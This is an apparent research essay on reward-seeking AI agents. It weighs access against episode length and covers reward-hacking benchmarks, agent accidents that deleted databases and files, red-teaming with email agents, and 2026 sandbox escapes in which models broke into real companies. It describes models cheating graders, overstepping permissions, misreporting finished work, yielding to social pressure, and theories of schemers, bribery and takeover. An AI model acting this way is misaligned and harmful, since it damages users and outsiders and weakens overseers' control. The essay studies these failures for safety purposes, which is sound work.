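Thaman (2026) varied both access and length in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, using 13 models from 2025 or earlier. The share of runs in which a model exploited a shortcut ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to pick out certain entries from a large log, which takes about eight tool calls to do honestly. It found a folder of the grader's data and copied the answers in two calls. Without access to that folder, it did the work properly.

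Hardening the environment with stricter checks and reduced file access cut the exploit rate across all the models from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed. Reducing file access alone cut exploits by a little over a third.

Thaman also linked tasks into chains. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks, became somewhat more common up to four, jumped at five, and then leveled off. Length alone probably doesn't explain the jump, because the fifth step is the first that the grader checks against criteria the agent can't see. At that point the agent can no longer confirm that honest work will pass.

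Another of Thaman's comparisons is better evidence that length affects motive. Harder versions of the tasks had the same shortcuts, but a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. o3's exploit rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, presumably because a shortcut becomes more attractive as the honest route gets longer. The harder versions also had tighter time and memory limits, which suggests that keeping episodes short with a strict limit on actions could push an agent toward a shortcut by leaving too little room for honest work.

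Closing one route to the reward can leave another open. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tried scripted attacks on machine learning tasks in which an agent could edit the scoring code or read the answers reserved for the final test. Locking the code and blocking access to the answers each stopped only one kind of attack, so both defenses were needed to stop every attack. When language models chose their own actions, they tampered with editable scoring code in half of all runs, and locking the code reduced successful tampering to zero. The models came from the TinyLlama and Qwen families, so the 50% rate is a poor guide to how often today's best agents would tamper.

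The behavior has continued in more capable models, but most of the results can't separate the effects of access and length. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that o3 hacked its reward in 0.7% of runs on one collection of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another. In the second collection, o3 could see the entire scoring function, which may explain the difference. METR notes that those tasks may also have been harder and that the software around the model was different.

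A year later, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. METR tried to estimate the length of tasks the model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

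The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that all five models whose cybersecurity tests it analyzed tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve, in which the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt did no damage, but it shows how an ordinary internet connection can offer a possible route to the grader. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes an early version of another test in which an agent succeeded in running code on the grader's machine through a flaw in the environment.

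Removing a model's access to leaked answers doesn't necessarily stop it from looking for them. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave recent coding models 20 difficult tasks in a sealed environment with no network connection, no permission to change files and no leaked answers. Nearly every model still searched for the solution, often starting with the code's version history and then moving on to the rest of the machine. Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. Some of the searches may have been ordinary work, since Gui's most serious category includes listing installed software. On a programmer's own computer, the same searches could reach passwords and unrelated projects.

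These counts don't establish why a model cheats. The experiment by Højmark and colleagues comes closer, because it changed only what the model believed about the preferences of its grader and of OpenAI's leadership. They tested a late snapshot from the o3 training run described earlier on a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. It broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completing tasks and the leadership preferred honesty, and 9% of the time when it had learned the reverse. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model's access and the length of the task were the same in both conditions.

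The rates in these studies depend heavily on the setting. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) compared models across 21 games and found that a model's tendency to hack in one setting did not predict its behavior in another. Running time could also become more important relative to access. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that several sources report exploits taking more steps than before. If that continues, a limit on the number of actions will prevent more of them.

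### Honest tests

An honest test gives an agent control of its own reward inside an isolated container, in an episode that can be very short. Carlsmith also describes a version in which the agent has no unusual control but has credible evidence that dishonest or harmful behavior will earn a reward in the current episode.

Carlsmith contrasts both versions with a trap, such as a fake opportunity to escape, which works only if it fools the agent. In an honest test, the agent's best option is supposed to be revealing its goal. This is fairly easy to arrange with an on-episode reward seeker, because developers know what to offer it. A schemer may have no interest in the computing power they offer, or may prefer to wait for a chance at much more, so they don't know what to offer it.

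An on-episode reward seeker should also be willing to reveal what it can do. Suppose developers want to know whether an agent can hack into a computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen. If making the banana appear earns full reward, the agent has no reason to hide its skill, whereas a schemer might deliberately fail.

However, the agent has to believe the offer. Redwood Research points out that the agent may expect the developers to interrupt as soon as it misbehaves and then train against what it did. An agent that thinks its real reward lies outside the container has a reason to leave the controls alone, just as Wentworth's AI leaves the simulated raters alone. Good behavior in the test could mean that the agent isn't a reward seeker, or only that it doesn't trust the developers. The developers could try to build a reputation for honesty, or train the agent to believe such offers,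 but neither is certain to work.

Developers can also ruin the test by how they respond to its results. If they train an agent not to take the reward, it may learn only to distrust the test. Discarding every model that takes the reward favors models that are just as misaligned but don't reveal it.

### Indifference to what happens afterwards

An agent that cares only about the current episode has no reason to prepare harm for later. Carlsmith worries that a schemer, by contrast, might weaken human control long before it could take over, for example by hiding a security flaw in an AI company's code that would help it escape later. He compares the bad work an on-episode reward seeker would mostly produce to buggy software that impresses a supervisor who knows nothing about programming. A schemer's work could be more like software designed to embezzle from the company without the supervisor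 noticing.

The same indifference removes some reasons for restraint. Redwood Research notes that a reward seeker may not mind getting caught, because it may not care what happens after it has rewarded itself and because the current episode is its only chance. A threat to retrain it next week wouldn't deter it, but a penalty before the episode ended might. Such agents are therefore easier to notice than patient schemers, but developers may notice them only after they have done harm.

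Suppose an agent can make the date-bug test pass either by fixing the code, which has a 95% chance of working, or by deleting the customer records, which has a 96% chance. If the agent wants only reward, it deletes the records, however valuable they are, because their value doesn't affect its reward. It also has no reason to spend an action on a backup first, unless someone rewards it for that. A real model probably has mixed motives, and even a slight concern for the customers could outweigh the extra percentage point.

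Indifference can also make one copy of a model useful for monitoring another. A monitor that wants only its own reward gains nothing by hiding the other copy's misbehavior, and it may lose reward if the developers find out. This works only while the developers can recognize the misbehavior themselves, because otherwise the monitor may expect no reward for reporting it.

### Cheap satisfaction and outcome enforcement

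Many reward seekers might also be easy to satisfy. In Redwood Research's essay on the risks from fitness-seekers, Mallen points out that developers can often give such an agent nearly everything it wants with few resources, and he suggests doing so for as long as the agent appears to cooperate. The agent would then have less reason to undermine the developers, and if it also wanted to help, it could concentrate on the work. Mallen calls the idea quite speculative and warns that it could make agents less useful.

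A simple calculation shows how far this might help. Suppose the agent's reward is either 0 or 1. If it cooperates, it gets 1 with probability $p$. If it tries to seize the reward process, it succeeds before the episode ends with probability $q$ and otherwise gets nothing. Seizing the process pays only if

$$q > p.$$

If honest work succeeds half the time, the agent gains from trying to seize the process when its chance of success, $q$, is above 50%. If the developers grant the reward 99% of the time, $q$ must be above 99%. Granting the reward more often therefore makes an attempt less attractive, but it can't rule one out, because more access or skill can raise $q$.

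Mallen expects that problem to become serious as agents improve. According to Redwood Research, fitness-seekers with enough capability and affordances are likely to disempower people deliberately to secure the outcome they want. People might be able to provide that outcome easily, but they are unpredictable, and at some point taking it by force could become more reliable than waiting for them.

He shares some of the skepticism about this claim because wanting a high reward on one episode is not a very ambitious goal. He also doubts that an AI would necessarily still be a fitness-seeker by the time it could take over. In the calculation, the agent also has to finish the takeover before the episode ends, which is another reason for caution. In a short episode, $q$ would normally be close to zero unless the agent started with extraordinary access. The length of the episode therefore matters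 much more for a takeover than for editing a test file.

An agent that is easy to satisfy is also easy to bribe. Mallen worries that another AI, or a person trying to take power, could promise reward in return for help. An on-episode reward seeker should accept only if it expects the promised reward to count toward its reward on the current episode. A network connection or a shared memory file could therefore be dangerous because the offer could arrive through it, even if the agent can't use it to reach the grader.

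### Motive and side effects

Access gives a reward seeker a reason to do harm when the agent can use it to raise its reward before the episode ends. Permission to edit tests or scoring code is the clearest case, followed by the ability to read hidden answers. A way to influence human raters also counts if it works before they submit their ratings. So does anything that leads to the grader, such as a credential for its machine. Money and compute usually matter less, but an agent could use money to bribe a rater or compute to search for a flaw in the grader.

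Most other access is dangerous mainly through side effects. An on-episode reward seeker fixing the date bug has no reason to look for ways to misuse the payroll password or the company card. But if the quickest route to its reward happens to damage the payroll system, it has no reason to take a slower one. The harm then depends on what the agent encounters during the task and what its permissions allow. An agent with no interest in reward could cause some of the same harm by accident.

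An agent that can delete the customer records has both the means and a motive to do harm, because deleting them hurts the customers and makes the test pass. Developers could remove the motive by having the test read a fixed copy of the records on a machine that the agent can't reach. The agent would then gain nothing by deleting the originals, but if it still had permission to delete them, it could do the same damage with one careless command.

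## Brief tasks with real-world permissions

In 2026 several people reported that AI agents had deleted databases or thousands of files while doing small jobs. These were mostly errors, and nobody has shown that any of the agents was seeking reward. The cases therefore show how much harm an action can do, but not how often a reward seeker would choose to do it. In the simple model, an accident sets a lower limit on $H$, because the most harmful policy open to the agent was at least as bad as what it did by accident.

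### A production database deleted in nine seconds

On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* while the data was still missing. Mahmoud Abdelwahab described it for the hosting company, Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, after Railway had recovered the data.

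The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, where programmers test changes before customers see them. When it hit a credential mismatch, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage on Railway. It found an access token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but the agent used it to send Railway a single request that deleted the production data, which Crane says took nine seconds.

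The backups disappeared too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway later recovered all the data, including the three months of reservations Crane had described as gone. It keeps separate offsite copies for disasters, and according to Abdelwahab the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours and that the recovery came two days after the deletion.

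Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether the token's access could have been narrower. Crane says Railway tokens can't be restricted by operation, environment or resource, so every token is in effect a master key. Abdelwahab says this token covered the whole account, but that narrower ones existed, including tokens for a single project or a single environment within it. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access. Both seem partly right. None of the three kinds of token Abdelwahab lists limits its holder to one operation, such as editing web addresses, but a token for the staging environment alone would probably have protected production.

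Once the agent had the token, no realistic time limit would have helped, since one request was enough. A tight limit on actions might have stopped it earlier, while it was still looking for a credential. In that respect the case resembles the lost-credential example and partly supports limiting duration. But the agent needed a similar number of actions for its legitimate work, and the token would still have been in the file for the next agent to find.

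If the token's access had been limited to web addresses, Railway could have rejected the request. Backups stored elsewhere would have made recovery that weekend much easier. Railway's dashboard already delayed the same deletion by 48 hours, during which a customer could undo it, but requests sent by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since added the delay to those requests. This doesn't change the length of an agent's episode, but it gives people two days to notice what the agent did and undo the deletion.

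The agent also had written instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless the user asked. After the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed only staging would be affected. A model's explanation of its own action is weak evidence of why it acted, but the instructions didn't stop the agent from sending the request. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing," and that enforcement has to come from the systems that receive the agent's requests.

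### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

The only evidence for the second case is one developer's account, in a Reddit post that has since disappeared. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported it on September 25, 2026. The developer was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software that analyzes historical stock-options data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechRadar's coverage, he had told the agent to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven jobs went well.

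The last job was to rebuild the test copy, which the developer called the mirror. Antipov (2026) explains in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that an existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 *junctions*, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk, in this case to the live project. The script treated each link as an ordinary folder and deleted the files it led to.

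The script logged 55,550 deletions in 103 seconds, or about 540 per second. Only 7,332 of those files belonged to the old mirror. The other 48,218, by the developer's count, were live project files. The script had already finished when the agent told him it had broken something.

Programmers usually recover from such accidents with Git, a system that stores earlier versions of a project's files. The script had also deleted much of Git's stored data, leaving a list of file names without their contents. The developer had no current copy on another machine. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable. Reddit users suggested file-recovery programs, but it isn't clear whether he recovered anything with them. Antipov cautions that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

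Clock time matters more here than in the PocketOS case. If the developer had limited each command to 60 seconds, the script would have stopped after roughly 32,000 deletions, and a ten-second limit would have stopped it after about 5,400. Limiting the number of actions would have prevented almost none of the damage, because a single action started the whole deletion. Dividing the work into smaller tasks wouldn't have helped, since the developer had already divided it into eleven and the deletion happened within one of them.

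The agent needed to read the live project and write to the mirror. If the operating system had given it read-only access to the live project, the script would have deleted the 7,332 files it was supposed to delete and failed on the rest. Such a restriction has to apply to a link's target, because the paths to the live files all appeared to lie inside the mirror. Claude Code has a built-in sandbox that restricts which files its commands can reach, but Antipov notes that on Windows it requires WSL2, an additional Linux component.

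### Home folders and family photos

A single short command can also cause a harmful deletion. Willison (2025) quotes one that Claude Code issued to remove three project folders, but which also included the symbol for the user's home folder at the end. It deleted most of the files on the user's Mac. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a variant from November 2025. The agent had accidentally created a folder named with the same symbol, a tilde, and when it tried to remove that folder, the computer interpreted the tilde as the home folder. In both cases, an agent that could write only inside its project folder would have received an error message, but even a one-action episode would have been long enough to do the damage.

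Newer models still make this kind of mistake, judging by the Tom's Hardware article *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. The problem isn't limited to Anthropic's models. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that OpenAI's coding agent deleted 700 gigabytes after he told it to remove unnecessary files from one project, though nobody appears to have verified this.

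In early 2026 the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, to organize his wife's desktop. He gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files, according to Docker, which sells software for isolating programs and so has a commercial interest in such stories. The agent deleted a folder of more than 15,000 family photos. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that it used the terminal, which bypasses the Trash, and that ordinary recovery tools failed. Apple's support staff then helped him restore the photos from iCloud.

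Davidov gave his permission in a sentence, but the computer would have let the agent delete any file in the folder. The photos were recovered from a copy that the agent's command hadn't destroyed. A surviving copy also saved PocketOS's data, but the developer with the 48,218 files had no current copy out of the script's reach. In these three cases, the lasting loss depended much more on whether such a copy existed than on how long the agent worked.

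### Agents with email accounts and a command line

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents real accounts and tools and invited researchers to make them fail. The team used OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to memory, messaging and other tools. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage, an email account and access to a Discord chat server. The agents could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights, and could edit their own operating instructions.

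Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break the agents. Every agent had an owner, and in many of the tests the researchers checked whether it would obey someone else.

A researcher who wasn't the owner of an agent named Ash had sent it an email that was lost through a technical error. He then claimed that time was running out and persuaded Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, followed by the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a Social Security number from its owner's email, but when asked to forward the whole email, it sent everything, including the number, bank details and medical information. In both cases, only the agent's judgment protected the mailbox. If the mail system had shown the agent only messages involving the person it was talking to, neither request would have worked, however long the conversation went on.

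Another incident complicates the case for narrow permissions. A researcher asked Ash to delete an email about a secret she had shared with it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it proposed resetting its whole email account. She approved the reset twice, and Ash erased its local email setup, which Ash's owner then had to reinstall by hand. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Removing a permission never increases $H$, but it can increase the harm that an obliging agent actually does, because the agent may turn to a cruder tool that it still has.

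The length of these interactions was a poor guide to the damage. In one experiment, two agents kept replying to each other for at least nine days. They used about 60,000 tokens, less than the 80,000 that Song and colleagues allow for a single training example in coding, and the main harm was wasted computing. But ten emails with attachments of about ten megabytes each were enough to disable an agent's mail server. When a researcher asked Ash to monitor a file, it started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. Ending the conversation then would have left both programs running.

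Duration did matter when the harm depended on persuasion. Ash had published the names of six researchers without asking them, and one of them complained. The researcher rejected each remedy Ash offered and demanded a larger one. Ash removed the names from its memory files, showed some of its internal records and finally agreed to leave the server, although it refused to delete its main memory file. These concessions took many messages, so a cap on the conversation's length would have limited them. The owner also easily reversed the last one. He told Ash that the server was its own and that it should kick out anyone who wanted it gone, and Ash stayed.

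Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such weaknesses exist and didn't try to estimate how common they are. They also describe attacks that failed, including a request to help forge emails. All the agents had broad access, so the study includes no comparison with more tightly restricted ones. It also provides little evidence of what the agents would do without prompting, because people initiated most of their actions and the agents seldom used the scheduling features that would have let them work alone.

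### Permissions and irreversible actions in ordinary use

A list of disasters gives a distorted picture because people rarely report the tasks that agents complete correctly. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security company Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. That number means little without the number of tasks that agents completed in the same period, which must be enormous. One Anthropic study of Claude Code alone drew on about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Many small accidents presumably go unreported too, so dividing the number of reported cases by the number of sessions wouldn't give a useful accident rate.

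Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has better figures on ordinary use. The company examined 998,481 *tool calls*, single uses of a tool by an agent, from customers who build products on its models. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls.

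These figures are reassuring about the typical action but less so about a whole task. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an episode of 40 actions would include at least one such action about 27% of the time:

$$1 - 0.992^{40} \approx 0.27$$

The rate of irreversible actions is probably below 0.8% for most agents, because these actions are likely to cluster in certain jobs, such as customer service. Most irreversible actions are also harmless. Anthropic's own example is sending an email to a customer. The 0.8% figure is therefore only loosely related to how often agents do serious damage.

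Claude classified the actions and didn't always have their full context. Some of the riskiest calls may have been simulations, and a person may have checked others later. Whether a deletion is reversible can also depend on facts the command doesn't show, as with Railway's offsite copies. The data cover only Anthropic's models and end in early 2026.

Anthropic also measured the length of Claude Code's turns, the time it works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from about 25 minutes the previous autumn. A turn isn't the same as an episode, but its length is still useful to compare with the accidents. A developer who cut off every turn at 45 seconds would interrupt ordinary work in about half of them, and an agent that already held the PocketOS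 token would still have had time to delete the database, which took about a fifth of that time.

People also tend to approve fewer individual steps as they get used to an agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by about 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. Watching may work well when an agent goes wrong slowly, but it is a poor defense against a deletion that takes nine seconds, which most people would notice only afterwards.

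Harder tasks get less supervision. A person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and that experienced users, who grant more freedom, may also bring harder tasks. If so, longer episodes tend to have looser permissions, which makes it difficult to tell from accident reports alone whether running time or access did more to cause the harm.

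The kind of tool matters as well. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) classifies 177,000 tools that agents can use through MCP, a common standard for connecting models to other software. It separates tools that read or reason about data from tools that act on the world, and tools for a narrow environment, such as a single service, from tools for a general one, such as a web browser. A command line is a general tool, and the agent used one in every deletion described here. Railway had already built safer routes for agents, including a set of predefined tools and an assistant that holds destructive changes for the user to review, but the PocketOS agent could bypass them all because it had a command line and a token.

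## Sandboxed tasks and sandboxes with an opening

An agent with a command line is much less dangerous in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside. If the PocketOS agent had worked in a sandbox with no live token and no route to Railway, its request to delete the database would have failed. But in 2026, several AI companies found that tests they believed were sealed had internet access, and that their models had used it to break into real organizations' computers.

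### What a sandbox removes and what it leaves

A sandbox for the date-bug task would contain a copy of the date library, some invented customer records and the tests. It would have no route to the internet or to the company's other machines. Any passwords in its files would be fake, and no payment card would work from inside it. Each episode would have its own storage, which the developers would erase afterwards. Developers can easily overlook shared storage. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, OpenAI's agents had been using an internal package manager as a message board before they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

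Even a good sandbox needs a connection to the outside. The language model usually runs on other machines, so its commands have to get in and the results have to get out. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks its testing partners to make this the only outside connection by default and to keep the keys for it outside the sandbox.

People also read the agent's output, and in the coding task they will probably install it. Somebody pays for the agent's computing power, and only a quota limits the bill. The reward process remains too, because something has to examine and score the agent's work. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed during a training run that its Mythos Preview model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Neither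 habit requires a network connection. Anthropic discarded three days of training to remove both habits.

The reward also has effects outside the sandbox, because training uses it to adjust the model's weights. To see where this could lead, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which earlier models had cheated or reviewers had found a way to cheat. In later simulations, the model was willing to break out of its sandbox, attack outside companies and tamper with its own reward. An on-episode reward seeker in a sealed sandbox cheats only to get reward in the current episode, but its developers may deploy a model that has learned from the cheating.

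### The same forty actions with and without live permissions

Suppose the same model gets forty actions to fix the date bug, once in a sealed sandbox and once with live permissions. With live permissions, it can delete the $5 million database from the earlier examples and make payments of up to $500 each.

| | Sealed sandbox | Live permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Can delete an invented copy | Can delete the $5 million database |
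| Money | Can't make payments | Can spend $20,000 |
| Network | Can't contact outside computers | Can send customer records to a stranger |
| Output | Can submit a harmful patch | Can submit a harmful patch |
| Compute | Can use up its quota | Can use up its quota |
| Reward process | Can exploit flawed tests | Can exploit flawed tests |

$H$, the greatest expected harm, stays above zero in the sandbox because an agent could write a patch that deletes the real database once the company installs it. If reviewers would catch 99% of such patches, the expected loss is about $50,000, a hundredth of the loss the agent could cause directly with live permissions. An on-episode reward seeker has no reason to write that patch, since the company would install it after settling the reward, but a schemer might have one.

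With 4,000 actions, the sandboxed agent could disguise the patch better, but it still couldn't send the database a command as long as the sandbox is sealed. The room in the proof by Cohen and colleagues had concrete walls and a vacuum around it, whereas an ordinary sandbox depends on software settings that somebody can get wrong.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) disclosed that the company's Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in. In September, it disclosed a fourth incident, which that review had missed, and published a longer assessment of the models' conduct.

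All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, built the exercises. Anthropic ran the models without its usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure what they could do. It told them that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. But the connection was open, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also put no limits on where the models could search. The runs were evaluations, not training, so they weren't episodes in the strict sense.

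In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions, it looked further and found a real company with almost the same name. It downloaded the users' email addresses, read private chats and deleted an account. The model recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Three other runs of the exercise attacked the same company.

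An internal research model lost its target when the practice machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model tested whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly concluded that this internet was a sealed replica, and broke into an unrelated organization's system. Later it recognized a real company's name and stopped.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had done something similar in January. It accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times. It also got administrator access to an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information.

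Anthropic is most worried about the last case, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all scanners that security companies use to check new packages. One scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the security company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

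### How Anthropic judged the models

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure," because the models had said they thought everything was simulated. By September, it had decided that it had relied too heavily on these statements. Anthropic now attributes the models' behavior partly to *biased reasoning*, meaning they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and to *recklessness*, a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

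The evidence is best for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed other copies of the model the results from the run one at a time, and they rated 79% as likely to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly written that a result was likely real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan and added clues that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it continued about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays. Adding a line that explicitly said the computer was on the public internet did stop it from publishing the package by the original route.

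Opus 4.7 responded more to whether it had permission. When Anthropic replayed its run, the model acted against the real company 69% of the time. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. A firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. An unenforced instruction can therefore make a large difference if the model heeds it, but the effect can fade quickly. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

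Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents, and no goal beyond the exercise. This shows that a goal confined to one task was enough to motivate attacks on strangers. The models weren't necessarily reward seekers, since they may have just wanted to finish the task. In another set of replays, Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model then gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone. One would expect this from either a reward seeker that believed the offer or a model reluctant to attack real systems.

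### Google's and Meta's models

Models from other companies had used the same opening. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that a Gemini model got into protected systems at three companies during a test by Irregular in May, believing the systems were part of the exercise. Google says the model caused no damage and stopped when it determined that the systems were real. Unlike Anthropic, Google doesn't regard the behavior as misalignment. According to an article that Willison (2026) quotes, Google had known about the incidents since July but confirmed them only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked.

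Meta disclosed in August that its Muse Spark model had exploited a weakness in another company's systems after a configuration error by Irregular gave the model internet access. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) cites reporting that the model also changed something in the hacked company's internal system. The same week, OpenAI (2026) reported that its own models had broken into a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target.

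Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says all of these disclosures stem from the same underlying issue, so they aren't independent evidence about how often sandboxes fail. They are better evidence about the models, because four companies trained their models separately and each had at least one that went through the opening.

### Actual access and believed access

In the simple model, $A$ is the access an agent really has. Anthropic's staff believed the exercises had no internet connection, in which case the models could have done very little harm to outsiders. In fact, the models had access to any weakly protected computer on the internet. The staff's belief was wrong from January at the latest until July, and nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed. Anthropic managed to contact two of the first three victims, and neither had detected the intrusion.

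The prompts also included the false claim that there was no internet, which gave the models a reason to dismiss real computers as fake. Anthropic now asks its partners to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," not as claims about the environment. Partners should also confirm that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation, and have the model under test try to escape from it under close supervision. Irregular adds that people constantly register new web addresses, so a fictional company's name can later become a real one's. That overlap would have been harmless if the internet connection had been closed.

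Even an accurate description of a sandbox can mislead readers about what an agent can reach. OpenAI described one of its environments as "highly isolated," and the only network route it deliberately allowed was for installing software packages. That route was enough for its agents to reach Hugging Face.

The immediate cause was certainly a configuration error, in which a testing company left a connection open. Irregular comes close to saying that the cases show only this when it argues that the main incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model. But the error did its damage by changing what the models could reach, not by making them more capable or their runs longer. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and this seems almost certain for the harm to outsiders.

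In late July the UK AI Security Institute ran similar exercises with internet access deliberately switched on. Scientific American reports that agents went outside the intended limits in 10 of 122 runs, and that Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions involved. In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into approving malicious code for a real software project. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

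Access is a much poorer guide to what an agent will do. Irregular reports that the models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs. Anthropic later built a simulated version of the exercises in which the only solution lay outside the permitted limits. Given the same opportunities, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12%. The exact rates depend on the set-up, and Anthropic's automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior, but access can't explain such large differences between the models.

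### Mitchell's and Hobbhahn's readings

In August, before Anthropic's longer assessment and the Google disclosure, Scientific American asked two researchers about these events. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions involved. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says. She compares the behavior to reward hacking and thinks a more immediate danger is people deliberately giving capable agents the tools and access to do harm.

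Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, is more concerned that agents repeatedly chose routes their operators hadn't authorized when they looked useful. He points out that AI companies still can't prevent this behavior, even though they stand to lose billions from it. He doubts that the problem is a quirk of one company's training, because models at several companies have behaved similarly.

Mitchell is right that people created most of the conditions for what happened by asking the models to attack something, removing the safeguards and leaving the connection open. But later evidence fits Hobbhahn's view somewhat better. The UK institute's agents sometimes exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended. Anthropic also tested simulated software and data engineering tasks that were unrelated to hacking but that a model could finish only by probing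 or crossing the sandbox's boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs.

Mythos 5.1 never did, which is a reason to doubt that the behavior is as persistent as Hobbhahn fears, although it still did serious harm in a third of the simulated hacking exercises. The two readings are compatible, because Mitchell is mostly explaining how the agents got so much access, and Hobbhahn why they used it.

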